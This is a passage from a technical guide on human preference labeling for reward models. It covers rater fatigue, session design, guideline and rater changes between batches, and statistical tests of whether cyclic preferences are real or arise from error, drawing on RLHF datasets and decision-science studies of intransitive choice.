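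Practice with a difficult task may help less if the rater lacks background knowledge. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), experts and non-experts labeled texts for attempts at social influence and later labeled some of them again. They took 5.9 minutes per text the second time, down from 6.6. Agreement among the experts rose from 0.383 to 0.405, a gain small enough that it may not be real. Agreement among the non-experts stayed at about 0.29.

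How raters are paid could also matter. A rater paid a fixed amount per label gains by hurrying, particularly late in a long day, while one paid by the hour does not. If a team changes how it pays, its old session limits may no longer work.

Language-model raters don't get tired. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) cites this as an advantage of automated raters, but adds that it concerns their stability, not their accuracy. The advantage is clearest when the team sends each pair in a separate request, because earlier pairs in a long prompt may influence the model's answers to later ones.

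### Planning a session

A session should start with warm-up pairs whose labels stay out of the training data. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that labeling times dropped over roughly the first 25 tweets, so 10 to 25 pairs is a reasonable number for a new rater. Fewer should do for someone who worked on the same task the day before. Answering just a question or two first may achieve little. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) found that such questions made no material difference to how often people reversed their answers in short surveys. Warm-up pairs are probably more useful with feedback. Participants in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) rated practice responses to five questions and discussed them as a group before they started.

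The same study limited sessions to 60 evaluations, with instructions to take breaks between sessions. At 45 seconds per pair, a full session takes 45 minutes. The evidence doesn't show that 60 is the right number, and a limit in minutes makes more sense when responses vary in length. A team can start with a similar limit and adjust it once it has data on its own raters.

Each rater should see the pairs in a different random order. If everyone works through the same list, everyone judges the last pairs while tired, and adding raters doesn't remove the resulting errors. A random order also lets the team measure fatigue, because the late pairs are then no harder on average than the early ones.

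Within that order, the three pairs of a complete triple should still be spaced out among other prompts, but all in one stretch of the session, perhaps 20 to 30 pairs long, to limit their exposure to drift. People may forget their earlier choices quickly. In a study cited by Jenke and King, 9,472 people answered the same question twice with only a few others in between, and none mentioned the repetition. Chat responses can be more memorable than survey questions, so a wider separation is safer.

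To measure the change in noise, the team shows some pairs twice early in the session and others twice late, with the same number of pairs between the two showings. Repeating an early pair at the end would mix early noise with late noise. The repeated pairs should have a clear difference in quality, because fatigue changes the answers to those pairs the most. The table shows how often a rater would reverse a choice on a repeat if fatigue halved the gaps. Its last column shows how many repeats each part of the session needs for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level.

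| Gap between the two responses | Reversals when fresh | Reversals when tired | Repeats needed in each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 47% | about 650 |
| 2 | 21% | 39% | about 95 |
| 3 | 9% | 30% | about 55 |

One session can't supply that many repeats, so the team will have to combine sessions, preferably from the same rater. Close pairs also produce many reversals without any fatigue. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same AI responses again after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers kept only the "much better" judgments for testing models because the "slightly better" ones were so inconsistent.

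Repeats can miss a rater who takes the shortcut of always picking the longer response, because that rater will give the same answer both times. The team can catch this by including pairs in which the longer response is clearly worse. Swapping the sides on the repeat, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did, exposes a rater who has started always clicking left, because that rater will pick the other response on every repeat. Long runs on one side are another warning. If the sides are random, a rater who reads the responses will choose the same side for all ten pairs in only about one of every 500 sets of ten.

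Time per label is a less dependable sign. Abdulmumin and colleagues' students more than doubled their speed during the project, but most of the speed-up came before agreement collapsed. Extremely fast answers, however, can be unreliable. Among Jenke and King's respondents, those who spent two seconds on a question reversed their answer about half the time, as often as if they had chosen at random. The rate leveled off at 22% for those who spent ten seconds or more. Randomly assigned time limits had a similar effect, so haste seems to have caused the reversals. Two chat responses take longer to read than those questions did, so the minimum plausible time for a label should depend on the length of the responses.

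The team can then plot the reversal rate against position in the session, along with the share of choices that went to the left response and to the longer one. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) includes a similar check. Two people labeled phrases as annoying or not, in random order and with hidden repeats. One person's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the items. The other's rose over the project, but the whole rise was a jump between two batches labeled on different days. The rate was flat within each batch, and the rise looked like gradual drift only when the batches were combined. A shorter session would not have prevented that jump. If reversals instead start rising after the 70th pair in session after session, the team should end sessions before that point and treat the labels already collected after it as less reliable.

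## Guidelines and raters that change between batches

Even a well-rested rater can contradict labels from an earlier batch, because the guidelines or the raters may have changed between batches. Either change can create a cycle when raters judge the three pairs of a triple by different standards, even if each standard is transitive.

### A change of guideline

Suppose that of three responses, A is the most correct and the longest, C is the least correct and the shortest, and B is in between on both. Raters are first told to choose the more correct response, so a rater picks A over B and B over C. The team then decides that answers are getting too long and tells raters to choose the shorter one. The same rater now picks C over A. The three labels form a cycle, although the rater followed the instructions every time and would have produced a transitive order under either version alone.

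Most mixtures of the two rules don't produce a cycle. If the rater had labeled A against B after the change, instead of C against A, the labels would have been B over A, B over C and A over C. These labels give a transitive order, B, A, C, which neither version of the guidelines supports. When one pair in a triple is labeled under a different rule from the other two, a cycle appears only if that pair contains the best and worst responses under the other pairs' rule, and the two rules disagree about which of them is better.

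The table shows how often these split triples are cyclic if the odd pair is chosen at random. The last column adds ordinary noise, with a gap of 1 between neighbors under both versions, as in the packing list example.

| Order under the new guideline | Cyclic split triples, no mistakes | Cyclic split triples, ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0% | 12.7% |
| Reversed in one triple in ten, otherwise the same | 3.3% | 14.4% |
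| Unrelated to the old order | 16.7% | 20.9% |
| Always reversed | 33.3% | 29.1% |

The rates in the last row are higher than coin flips would produce, so Bradley–Terry noise alone can't explain them. But a team that pools its batches may never see them. Suppose the new guideline always reverses the order, and a random half of all pairs are labeled before the change and the rest after. Some triples then fall entirely on one side of the change, which lowers the overall cycle rate to 25%. In the pooled labels each response wins about as often as it loses, so the fitted scores are nearly equal and the chance baseline is also 25%. The team would conclude that its raters were flipping coins, when they were following two clear rules. Fitting scores separately for each batch avoids this mistake.

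When guidelines change, the sum of the three percentages around a cycle can also exceed the limit of 200, because the mixture of orders is no longer the same for all three pairs. In the example, each majority could be unanimous, for a total of 300.

### A vague guideline

Raters can also change criteria within a batch if the guidelines let them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping for diverse data. A rater with such instructions might compare response A with B and B with C on correctness, but C with A on brevity.

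If the rater picks a criterion at random for each pair, and picks correctness 70% of the time, 21% of triples like this one will be cyclic. Those cycles won't be stable, because the rater will often use another criterion the next time.

A rater may instead switch criteria by a fixed rule, such as judging by correctness unless one response is much shorter. Suppose A and B differ by only one point on brevity, as do B and C. The rater judges both pairs by correctness, preferring A to B and B to C. But C beats A by two points on brevity, so the rater chooses C over A. This rater will produce the same cycle every time. The rule "Choose the more correct response unless it is much longer" would seem sensible in written guidelines, so guidelines can prescribe a cycle without being vague.

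Researchers disagree about whether a cycle caused by switching criteria is an artifact. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that most apparent cycles come from transitive preferences that vary from moment to moment. If they are right, a guideline that fixed the criterion would remove the cycle without distorting any preference. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* argues instead that people often compare options one dimension at a time and judge each option relative to the others on offer, which produces intransitive preferences. In that case, fixing the criterion would replace the rater's preference with the team's.

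The first view fits random switching better, and the second fits the rater with a rule. For a team building a reward model, whether the cycle counts as an artifact also depends on what the labels are for. If the developer already has a policy on how much length matters, raters who switch criteria are making up for guidelines that don't state it, and the cycle is an artifact. If the developer wants to learn how users weigh length against correctness, making raters use a single criterion would remove the information the developer wants to collect.

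Some experiments suggest that instructions can reduce cycles without naming a criterion. Son (2005), in *Holistic versus Analytical Processing in Preference Transitivity*, had people choose between pairs of products. Their choices were more transitive when they thought about three people who would like each product than when they thought about three of its features. Their choices were also more transitive when they thought about why they would buy a product than when they thought about how they would use it. Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, found in five experiments that people chose more consistently when they relied more on their emotional reactions. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments in which choices were much more transitive when the display made it easy to judge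 each option as a whole, though people differed widely.

None of these experiments used chat responses, and more transitive choices aren't necessarily better ones. A rater who goes by overall feeling may consistently reward a confident tone. For responses with both strengths and weaknesses, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite approach of asking raters about each criterion separately, or at least telling them which matters more. A team can combine the two kinds of advice by stating in the guidelines how to weigh the criteria and asking raters to form a view of each whole response before comparing them. It could test that wording on a few hundred triples before adopting it.

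### A change of raters

Now suppose the guidelines stay the same, but 70% of people rank the responses A, B, C and the other 30% rank them C, A, B. If everyone judges every pair, all of them prefer A to B, and 70% prefer B to C and A to C, so the majority preferences are transitive. But if raters from the first group label A against B and B against C in one batch, and raters from the second group label C against A in the next, the data contain a cycle even though each rater's preferences are transitive.

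The groups don't have to be completely separate, because C will beat A in the second batch whenever more than half of that batch's raters come from the second group. Hiring more raters with the same backgrounds for each batch makes the cycle more certain.

Using more raters does help if the team draws them at random from the whole population for every pair. With one label per pair, 21% of triples like this one would be cyclic. Taking the majority of three raters lowers that to 17%, and the majority of eleven lowers it to 7%.

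A cycle can also come from Condorcet's paradox, in which three equal groups of raters rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. To tell the two cases apart, the team can have one mixed group label all three pairs. The majorities will become transitive in the 70–30 example but stay cyclic in Condorcet's paradox.

The paradox also requires a particular kind of disagreement. Suppose raters differ only in their ideal response length, and each prefers whichever response is closer to it. If an odd number of such raters all judge every pair, their majority preferences can't form a cycle. But a cycle can appear when different batches of these raters judge different pairs. If the first batch's raters like long answers, they may choose the long A over the medium B, and B over the short C. If the second batch's raters like short answers, they will choose C over A. A team that finds a cycle across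 batches should therefore check who labeled each pair before concluding that its raters' preferences can't be reconciled.

### How far instructions and raters move labels

Two reasonable instructions can produce nearly opposite labels. Bai and colleagues collected one set of choices for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and found that reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. On many pairs, then, the response that seems more helpful also seems more harmful. But the two sets came from different kinds of conversation, so the result doesn't show how often raters would reverse their choice on the same pair if given the other instruction.

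OpenAI's instructions to raters changed while it was developing its InstructGPT models, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Raters put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Those were separate datasets, but pooling them would recreate the correctness and brevity example. Outsiders often can't check for such changes. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their training, found no mention of how raters should prioritize conflicting goals for GPT-4 or later work.

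Even clarifications can change labels. While collecting ratings for *HelpSteer2*, a public dataset from Nvidia, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) clarified how to rate ambiguous cases, such as the helpfulness of a response to an unclear prompt, and removed raters they didn't trust. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they also collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three that agreed most, which raises agreement by itself, so it's unclear how much the clarifications contributed.

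Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used two labeling companies. Scale AI's raters handled general, science and coding prompts, and Translated's raters handled prompts in languages other than English. Scale AI's raters mostly called one response "better", while Translated's more often said "slightly better". The companies may have trained their raters differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. The guidelines also differed. Raters of code had to consider comments and coding style, and raters of multilingual responses had to penalize answers in the wrong language. Since the two companies labeled different prompts, the data can't separate these explanations.

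The mix of raters can change the majority view even when everyone gets the same instructions. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues split these raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, and took the majority view on whether it was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority view on 18.6% of prompts.

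That figure is probably too high. According to their appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent raters counted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent ones did. The total, 28 of 150 prompts, matches the 18.6%, so the filtering seems to have flipped only 17, or about 11%. With samples of five, some flips could also be due to chance.

The measure of consistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on one theme with how much they vary among random prompts. The prompts deliberately range from harmless to dangerous, so a rater who distinguishes mild from severe prompts on the same theme can look inconsistent. Still, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so a project that replaced one half with the other would get noticeably different labels even if its guidelines stayed the same.

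Matching new raters to old ones by background would not solve this. In the original analysis of PluriHarms, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed them to interact. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted consistency either.

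All this evidence concerns changes in labels, not cycles. PluriHarms contains ratings of single prompts, and none of the preference projects described here compares how often cycles occur within and across batches. Logically, changing the guidelines or raters between batches can create cycles, but the share of cycles in real preference data that arise this way remains to be measured.

### Keeping batches comparable

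Every version of the guidelines needs a number and a record of what changed, including examples, button labels and answers to raters' questions. The answers are easy to overlook. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that OpenAI sent instructions to its raters and discussed tasks with them on Slack, and that its labeling interfaces went through several versions. One reply in a chat channel can change how half the raters treat long responses. It is safer to collect such replies and release them to everyone at the start of the next batch, unless a serious error needs correcting immediately.

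The same applies to small edits. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are not equivalent, because the second adds a criterion.

Every label should include the rater's identifier, the batch, the guideline version, the layout and the time. Without these fields, nobody can tell whether the labels in a cycle came from different raters or guideline versions. A sample record from OpenAI's *summarize from feedback* dataset includes the rater and the batch. The rater identifiers can be random codes, so the team doesn't have to publish anyone's name.

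Keeping each triple within one batch, and preferably with one rater, prevents most of these cycles and can also save money. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters compared up to three pairs among three summaries of the same text, because reading the text was much of the cost. The disadvantage was more closely correlated labels. If the guidelines change partway through a triple, raters should relabel all three pairs. Relabeling only the disputed pair under the new rule leaves the triple split between two sets of guidelines, even if it wasn't split before.

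Labeling all three comparisons of a triple in the same batch prevents these cycles, but the labeling criteria can still drift between batches. If raters favor correctness in one batch and brevity in the next, every triple can be transitive while the reward model learns from two conflicting rules. HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, so no change in its guidelines could have produced a cycle within a prompt.

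To detect drift, the team needs a shared set of pairs that raters label again in every batch. Several projects have had raters label some of the same material. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) collected answers from five raters on 5% of its queries, and the OpenAI team that used Slack gave about 5% of tasks to ten raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) drew 10% to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. These overlaps were mainly for comparing raters with one another, rather than for detecting drift between batches.

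Some labels will change anyway, as about a third did after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose a team has 300 shared pairs, and 96 labels (32%) normally reverse, about half of them toward the shorter response. After a new guideline, 105 labels reverse, 70 of them toward the shorter response. The reversal rate has risen only to 35%, which is unremarkable, but a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times.

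The shared set should include pairs in which the criteria conflict, such as a correct but long answer against a short one with a minor error. Pairs in which one response is better by every criterion are useless for this check, since reweighting the criteria can't reverse the preference. The team should also replace a few pairs in each batch, because raters may start to remember them and newer models produce different kinds of responses.

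If the guidelines and the raters change at the same time, the shared pairs will show a shift but not its cause. The easiest solution is to change one at a time. If that isn't possible, some of the old raters can label the shared pairs under the new guidelines, and some of the new raters can label them under the old ones. The new raters should use the old guidelines first, so that the new ones don't influence those labels.

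For a language-model rater, the prompt is the guideline and an updated model is in effect a new rater, so the team should record the versions of both the prompt and the model. Relabeling with a model costs little, so the team can often run the new version on the whole previous batch, which is better than relying on a small shared set.

### Comparing cycle rates within and across batches

With identifiers on every label, the team can divide its complete triples into four groups. The table lists what can produce cycles in each.

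| | All three pairs in one batch | Pairs from different batches |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | Random error, fatigue, switching criteria | The same causes, plus changed guidelines |
| Several raters | The same causes, plus disagreement between raters | All of these, plus a changed mix of raters |

Comparing the two groups in the top row shows how much a change of batch matters when the rater stays the same. A difference between them usually points to a change in the guidelines, though a rater's own standards can also shift. Bai and colleagues found that the gaps between their models' scores had narrowed since an earlier experiment. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but thought that different raters, or raters who had grown used to better models, might also have contributed.

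A raw comparison of cycle rates can mislead, because later batches often contain pairs of responses that are closer in quality. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches of preference labels for Meta's chat models. Over time, raters much more often called the responses nearly equal or said they were unsure. The paper attributes this to improvements in the models that wrote the responses, but the cause is hard to isolate because new raters kept joining and existing ones were becoming more familiar with the task. Smaller quality gaps produce more cycles by chance, so the team should calculate a separate chance baseline for each group, using gaps estimated within each batch.

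A team can get a clearer answer by randomly assigning triples to two groups. It picks 1,000 prompts with three responses each, puts 500 triples in each group, and gives each triple to one rater. In the first group, the rater labels all three pairs in the current batch. In the second, the rater labels two pairs in the current batch and the remaining pair, chosen at random, in the next. If the gaps between responses are like those between the packing lists, the first group should contain about 64 cycles. The second should contain about the same number if nothing important changes between batches, or about 105 if the new guideline's order is unrelated to the old one.

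Smaller changes are much harder to detect by comparing cycle rates. If the new guideline reverses the order in only one triple in ten, the team would need about 7,000 triples in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If the team knows what changed, using shared pairs requires far fewer labels. Suppose the new rule favors brevity, and the team picks only pairs in which the shorter response used to win 27% of the time and should now win 73%. Fewer than 20 labels under each version would then give the same chance of detection. Comparing cycle rates is more useful for changes that nobody wrote down, because the team doesn't have to guess which criterion changed.

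## Testing whether a cycle belongs to the rater

To find out whether a particular rater really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the team has to give that rater the same three pairs again, without saying that they are repeats, and see whether the same cycle recurs. Comparing cycle rates between groups of labels can show that a project has too many cycles, but not whether a particular rater's cycle is real.

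### Running the retest

The rater should judge all three pairs again, not just the one that looks wrong, because the cycle doesn't show which label is wrong. Reversing any one of the three choices produces a transitive order. The rater may rank the responses A, B, C and have chosen C over A by mistake, or may rank them B, C, A and have chosen A over B by mistake.

A repeat test should show each pair with its sides swapped, because position bias recurs when the layout stays the same. If A appears to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A, a rater who always clicks left chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Repeating that layout reproduces the cycle every time, so it looks like a perfectly stable preference, whereas swapping the sides reverses the cycle. Swapping also exposes weaker biases. If the three responses are equally good and the position bias h is 1, a rater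 who has given this cycle once has a 39% chance of giving it again in the same layout, but only a 2% chance after the swap.

In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) showed students each pair of gambles twice per session, once with the positions swapped. Someone who always pressed the same button would have contradicted themselves on every pair, and someone who pressed at random would have been consistent on about half. Two of the 24 students were consistent on close to half the pairs, and Birnbaum excluded their data from the analysis.

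Other conditions should match the first round as closely as possible, including the guidelines, the buttons and the point in the session. If the first labels came from the third hour of a shift and the retest comes first thing in the morning, a cycle that vanishes could have been a random slip or could have been caused by fatigue. If the original labels came from different versions of the guidelines, the team should retest all three pairs under the current version.

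The time between repeats also matters. Birnbaum's students reversed 13.5% of their choices within a session but 18.1% between sessions, even though all 30 sessions fit into two hours. Reversals within a session are mostly slips, but later ones also include changes of mind. A rater who gives a cycle twice in one afternoon and a transitive order a week later held the cyclic preference only briefly, if at all.

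These precautions don't remove cycles that arise when raters settle close pairs by length. If a cycle keeps recurring under forced choice, the team should therefore run one more round with a tie option.

The retest should also include triples that were not cyclic the first time. The students in Peterson and Brown's study reversed 61% of the choices that had looked like mistakes and only 9% of the others, so an error rate estimated from retested cycles alone would be far too high.

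Retesting raters takes time and money. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes counting cycles instead, partly because repeated items lengthen the job and tired raters relax their standards. Counting is a sensible first screen, but it can't separate a noisy rater from one with a cyclic preference. Many chat labels also rest on vague criteria such as overall quality, which let raters judge different pairs on different grounds. Amidei concedes that counting works poorly for such criteria.

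### Weighing a cycle that returns

A cycle can return by bad luck. The true-and-error model, which Birnbaum traces to a 1971 paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic, gives the odds of that. It assumes that the rater has a true preference on each pair, which stays the same in both rounds, and that each answer has a probability e of contradicting it. A reversal requires exactly one error in two answers, so

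P(reversal) = 2e(1 − e).

If raters reverse 18% of their choices, e is 0.1. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people reversed 32% of their choices when they judged the same AI responses again after three days. If none of them had changed their minds, e would be 0.2.

With many raters, the same data can also be used to estimate how many truly prefer each option. If p is the share who prefer A, the probability of choosing A both times is p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e². *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives an example in which 327 people chose twice between the same two gambles. Of these, 181 chose the safer gamble both times, 75 chose the riskier one both times, and 71 switched. The 71 are 22% of the total, so e is about 0.12, and the best estimate is that 72% truly preferred the safer gamble.

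Suppose the error rate e is 0.1 on every pair. A truly cyclic rater gives the same cycle in both rounds by making no errors in six answers, which has a probability of 0.9⁶, or 0.53. A transitive rater has to make the same single error in each round, which has a probability of (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)², or 0.0066. A cyclic rater is therefore 81 times as likely as a transitive rater to produce the repeated cycle.

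The factor of 81 comes entirely from the one pair on which the two raters' true preferences differ, since (0.9 / 0.1)² = 81. If that pair was hard and the rater erred on it 30% of the time, the factor would be only about 5. Failure to repeat a cycle is also weak evidence against a true cycle, because a truly cyclic rater with an error rate of 0.1 will fail to repeat it 27% of the time.

Truly cyclic preferences may be rare, and if they are, most repeated cycles can be accidental despite the factor of 81. Suppose raters judge 1,000 triples twice, and their true preferences are cyclic in 10 of them. About 5 of those 10 will produce the same cycle both times, but so will about 7 of the other 990, so more than half of the repeated cycles are accidental. The table gives the probability that a repeated cycle is real for other shares of truly cyclic triples.

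| Triples with a truly cyclic preference | Same cycle twice, e = 0.1 | Same cycle twice, e = 0.2 | Same cycle three times, e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.5% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1% | 45% | 14% | 39% |
| 5% | 81% | 46% | 77% |
| 20% | 95% | 80% | 94% |

There seems to be no estimate of the starting share for chat responses. For gambles, estimates range from about 1% to nearly 30%, counting cycles in both directions, and the highest estimate comes from gambles designed to provoke cycles. If the error rate is 0.2, as the three-day retest implies, two rounds are rarely enough to show that a cycle is real.

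If one rater judges each of three pairs twice, there are too few answers to estimate e, so the team has to pool repeats across many triples or raters. The full analysis of a triple allows eight possible true patterns, two of them cyclic, and a separate error rate for each pair. Two rounds of answers can combine in 64 ways. The team finds the share of each pattern and the error rates that best fit how often each combination occurs, then checks whether the fit gets significantly worse when the shares of the two cyclic patterns are set to zero.

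Separate error rates matter because errors can depend on more than the gap between two scores, which is all they depend on in the Bradley–Terry model. Birnbaum describes someone who can't decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. Offered Rome or Rome plus a dollar, this person always takes the extra dollar, so the model would put a very large gap between those two options. But the dollar doesn't settle the choice between Rome and Paris. Similarly, a rater could always prefer a chat response to the same response with a typo, yet remain undecided between either version and a third response.

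The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend for chat responses. A rater who does not know that a claim is false will miss the mistake in both rounds, and the true-and-error model then counts the effect of that mistake as part of the rater's true preference. A cycle can therefore recur even when the rater is not well informed. Showing the rater a fact-check before another round would test whether the cycle persists.

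### Early retests

Tucker (1972), in *An Investigation of Intransitive Choice Behavior*, ran the basic retest on opinions instead of gambles. Participants filled in five questionnaires on two occasions. One questionnaire presented all 105 possible pairs of 15 statements about Vietnam, and participants picked the statement in each pair that came closer to their own view. Tucker looked for cycles that appeared both times and found them in only one person, on one questionnaire.

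Tucker then tested whether cycles were simply a sign of inconsistent answering by comparing measures of cycles, changed answers and how sharply people distinguished the items. Cycles were a sign of inconsistency on three of the five questionnaires. On the other two, they were neither stable nor equivalent to inconsistency, which could happen if people switched criteria from one sitting to the next. Opinion statements are probably closer to chat responses than gambles are, so Tucker's finding is a reason to start near the top of the table above.

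Researchers can also look for true cycles without a retest. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* adjusted its medical treatments after a pilot so that random errors would produce the two directions of cycle about equally often. A clear surplus of one direction would then have been hard to attribute to error. Of 98 students, 6 gave a cycle in one set of treatments, split 5 to 1 between the directions, and 8 gave one in the other set, split 6 to 2. Neither split was significant. The rarer direction was the one that people would produce by choosing whichever treatment wins on more qualities, so there was little sign of that habit.

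### The dispute over Tversky's gambles

Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment is the most famous evidence that individuals can have cyclic preferences. Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles, and offered them each pair from a set of five gambles 20 times. A student counted as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time, and by that standard several students had cycles. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne applied a more suitable statistical test and found that only one of those cycles was significant.

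Regenwetter and colleagues object to treating a majority cycle as evidence of a cyclic preference, because the adviser who picks the meeting place nearest her classroom has a majority cycle but never a cyclic preference. They therefore tested whether each student could have been drawing a transitive order at random before every choice. With five gambles, a student could have done so as long as, for any three gambles A, B and C, the percentages of choices for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to no more than 200. Six of Tversky's eight students exceeded this limit for at least one set of three gambles, but only one did so by more than chance could explain.

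The same test gave similar results elsewhere. Of 107 sets of choices pooled across people, 12 broke the limit, 4 of them significantly, about as many as expected by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Only 2 of the 54 results broke the limit significantly, and both came from the same student. Another student's choices contained 49 cycles in 200 triples, about as many as coin flips would produce, yet fit a mixture of transitive orders perfectly.

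Birnbaum objects that this test uses only the percentages for each pair and ignores which choices occurred together. He imagines two people who each judge three options in 100 separate rounds.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with the order A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Rounds with the order C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Rounds with the order B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Rounds with the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
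| Rounds with the opposite cycle | 0 | 34 |
| Chose A over B | 66% | 66% |
| Chose B over C | 67% | 66% |
| Chose C over A | 67% | 66% |

The first person is transitive in every round and the second in none, but their percentages are almost identical and both pass the test. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect 77% of violations, but that estimate is for percentages outside the limits. Collecting more choices would not help detect the second person's intransitivity.

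The test can also indicate a cyclic preference where none exists. Suppose someone with the fixed order A, B, C errs 10% of the time on A against B and on B against C, but 30% of the time on A against C. They then choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 30% of the time, which adds up to 210. Because unequal error rates alone can push the total past the limit of 200, a total slightly above 200 does not prove that the rater has a cyclic preference.

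Treating each choice as an independent draw has another problem. In the data from the replication, Birnbaum found that 15 of the 18 students gave more similar answers in rounds close together than in rounds far apart. People seem to keep one preference order for a while and then drift to another, and a team should expect the same of raters over a long project.

The two sides disagree more about the method than about the facts. Birnbaum accepts that the evidence for Tversky's cycles is weak, and cites an estimate that only 1% of people choosing among similar gambles were truly cyclic. *Risky decision making* (2016) likewise reports that few people in later studies behaved as Tversky's explanation predicts. But Birnbaum points to one student in the replication who gave the same cycle among four gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. That could be a coincidence, since there were five gambles to search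 through. The student's majority choices formed the same cycle, although the test that Regenwetter and colleagues used found no significant violation. Birnbaum therefore thinks a majority cycle is a useful hint of where to look for cyclic preferences, though not proof of them.

### Gambles built to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed gambles on which the reasonable rule of choosing whichever gamble is more likely to pay more would produce a cycle. In one triple, the first gamble pays £15 or £3, the second pays a sure £10, and the third pays £27 or £5. The first beats the second two times in three, the second beats the third two times in three, and the third beats the first five times in nine.

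The hundred students had no option to call two gambles equal. In 10 of the 11 triples, excluding one that served as a control, 26.5% of the sets of three answers formed a cycle. Coin flips would give 25%, so the repeated answers are more informative. If errors had caused the cycles, they should have been rare when a student gave the same three answers both times. Students did so in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of those, or 32%, were cycles, a higher share than in the answers overall. The more consistent half of the students also averaged more cycles, 6.2 out of a possible 20, against 4.6 for the less consistent half.

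This is much better evidence than a raw count, though 55 of the 117 repeated cycles came from just three of the ten triples, the same three in which Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that Birnbaum's reanalysis generally supported the original conclusion and that the experimenters had not committed to a direction for the cycles.

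The triple with the most cycles is also one of two that the true-and-error model fits badly. On the £15, £10 and £27 gambles, 26 students gave the same cycle twice, and another 8 reversed all three choices the second time, giving the opposite cycle. At the error rates Birnbaum estimated, fewer than one student should have done that. Something besides independent errors affected the answers, perhaps the ranking task that came between the two rounds.

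Birnbaum's 2021 experiment tested whether a few people cycle all the time or many people cycle occasionally. It used the four triples with the most cycles and collected 60 answers to every pair from each student. Of the 22 students in the analysis, 7 had statistically significant cycles on at least one triple at least part of the time. For 20 of the 22, the most common pattern was transitive. Across everyone, cycles made up an estimated 14% of true preferences.

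The individual records are more informative than the average. One student had the same cyclic preference an estimated 95% of the time. Another gave a cycle on two of the triples in 110 of 120 cases, and a transitive order on the other two in 113 of 120. A third gave mostly transitive answers for 21 sessions, then gave the same cycle 64 times in a row in the last eight. The third student's percentages add up to between 152 and 178 around the loop, well below the limit of 200, so the test Regenwetter and colleagues used would have missed the cycles.

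These results are strong evidence that some people have stable cyclic preferences, at least for an hour or two, but they do not show that such preferences carry over to other settings. For the £15, £10 and £27 gambles, Birnbaum had estimated that 51% of the original students held the more common cycle. In the new experiment, which used the same numbers in dollars, the estimate was 2%. The new experiment also used different students and a different display, in which a single draw of a colored marble determined what every gamble paid. A team that finds a stable cycle in one labeling interface should therefore test for it in another before concluding that the preference belongs to the rater.

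Consistent choices may not reflect careful comparison. In each session of the experiment, Birnbaum also included two pairs in which one gamble was plainly better, paying at least as much for every color of marble. Two students repeated 99% of their choices in the main part of the experiment but picked the worse gamble in all 60 of these checks. They seem to have chosen the gamble with the narrower range of prizes every time, without comparing the amounts. Birnbaum suggests that people may have learned such strategies from the design, which repeatedly paired safe gambles with risky ones. Raters who see hundreds of similar pairs could easily adopt one too. A retest should therefore include a few pairs in which one response is obviously better.

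### Raters who do not notice that their choice has changed

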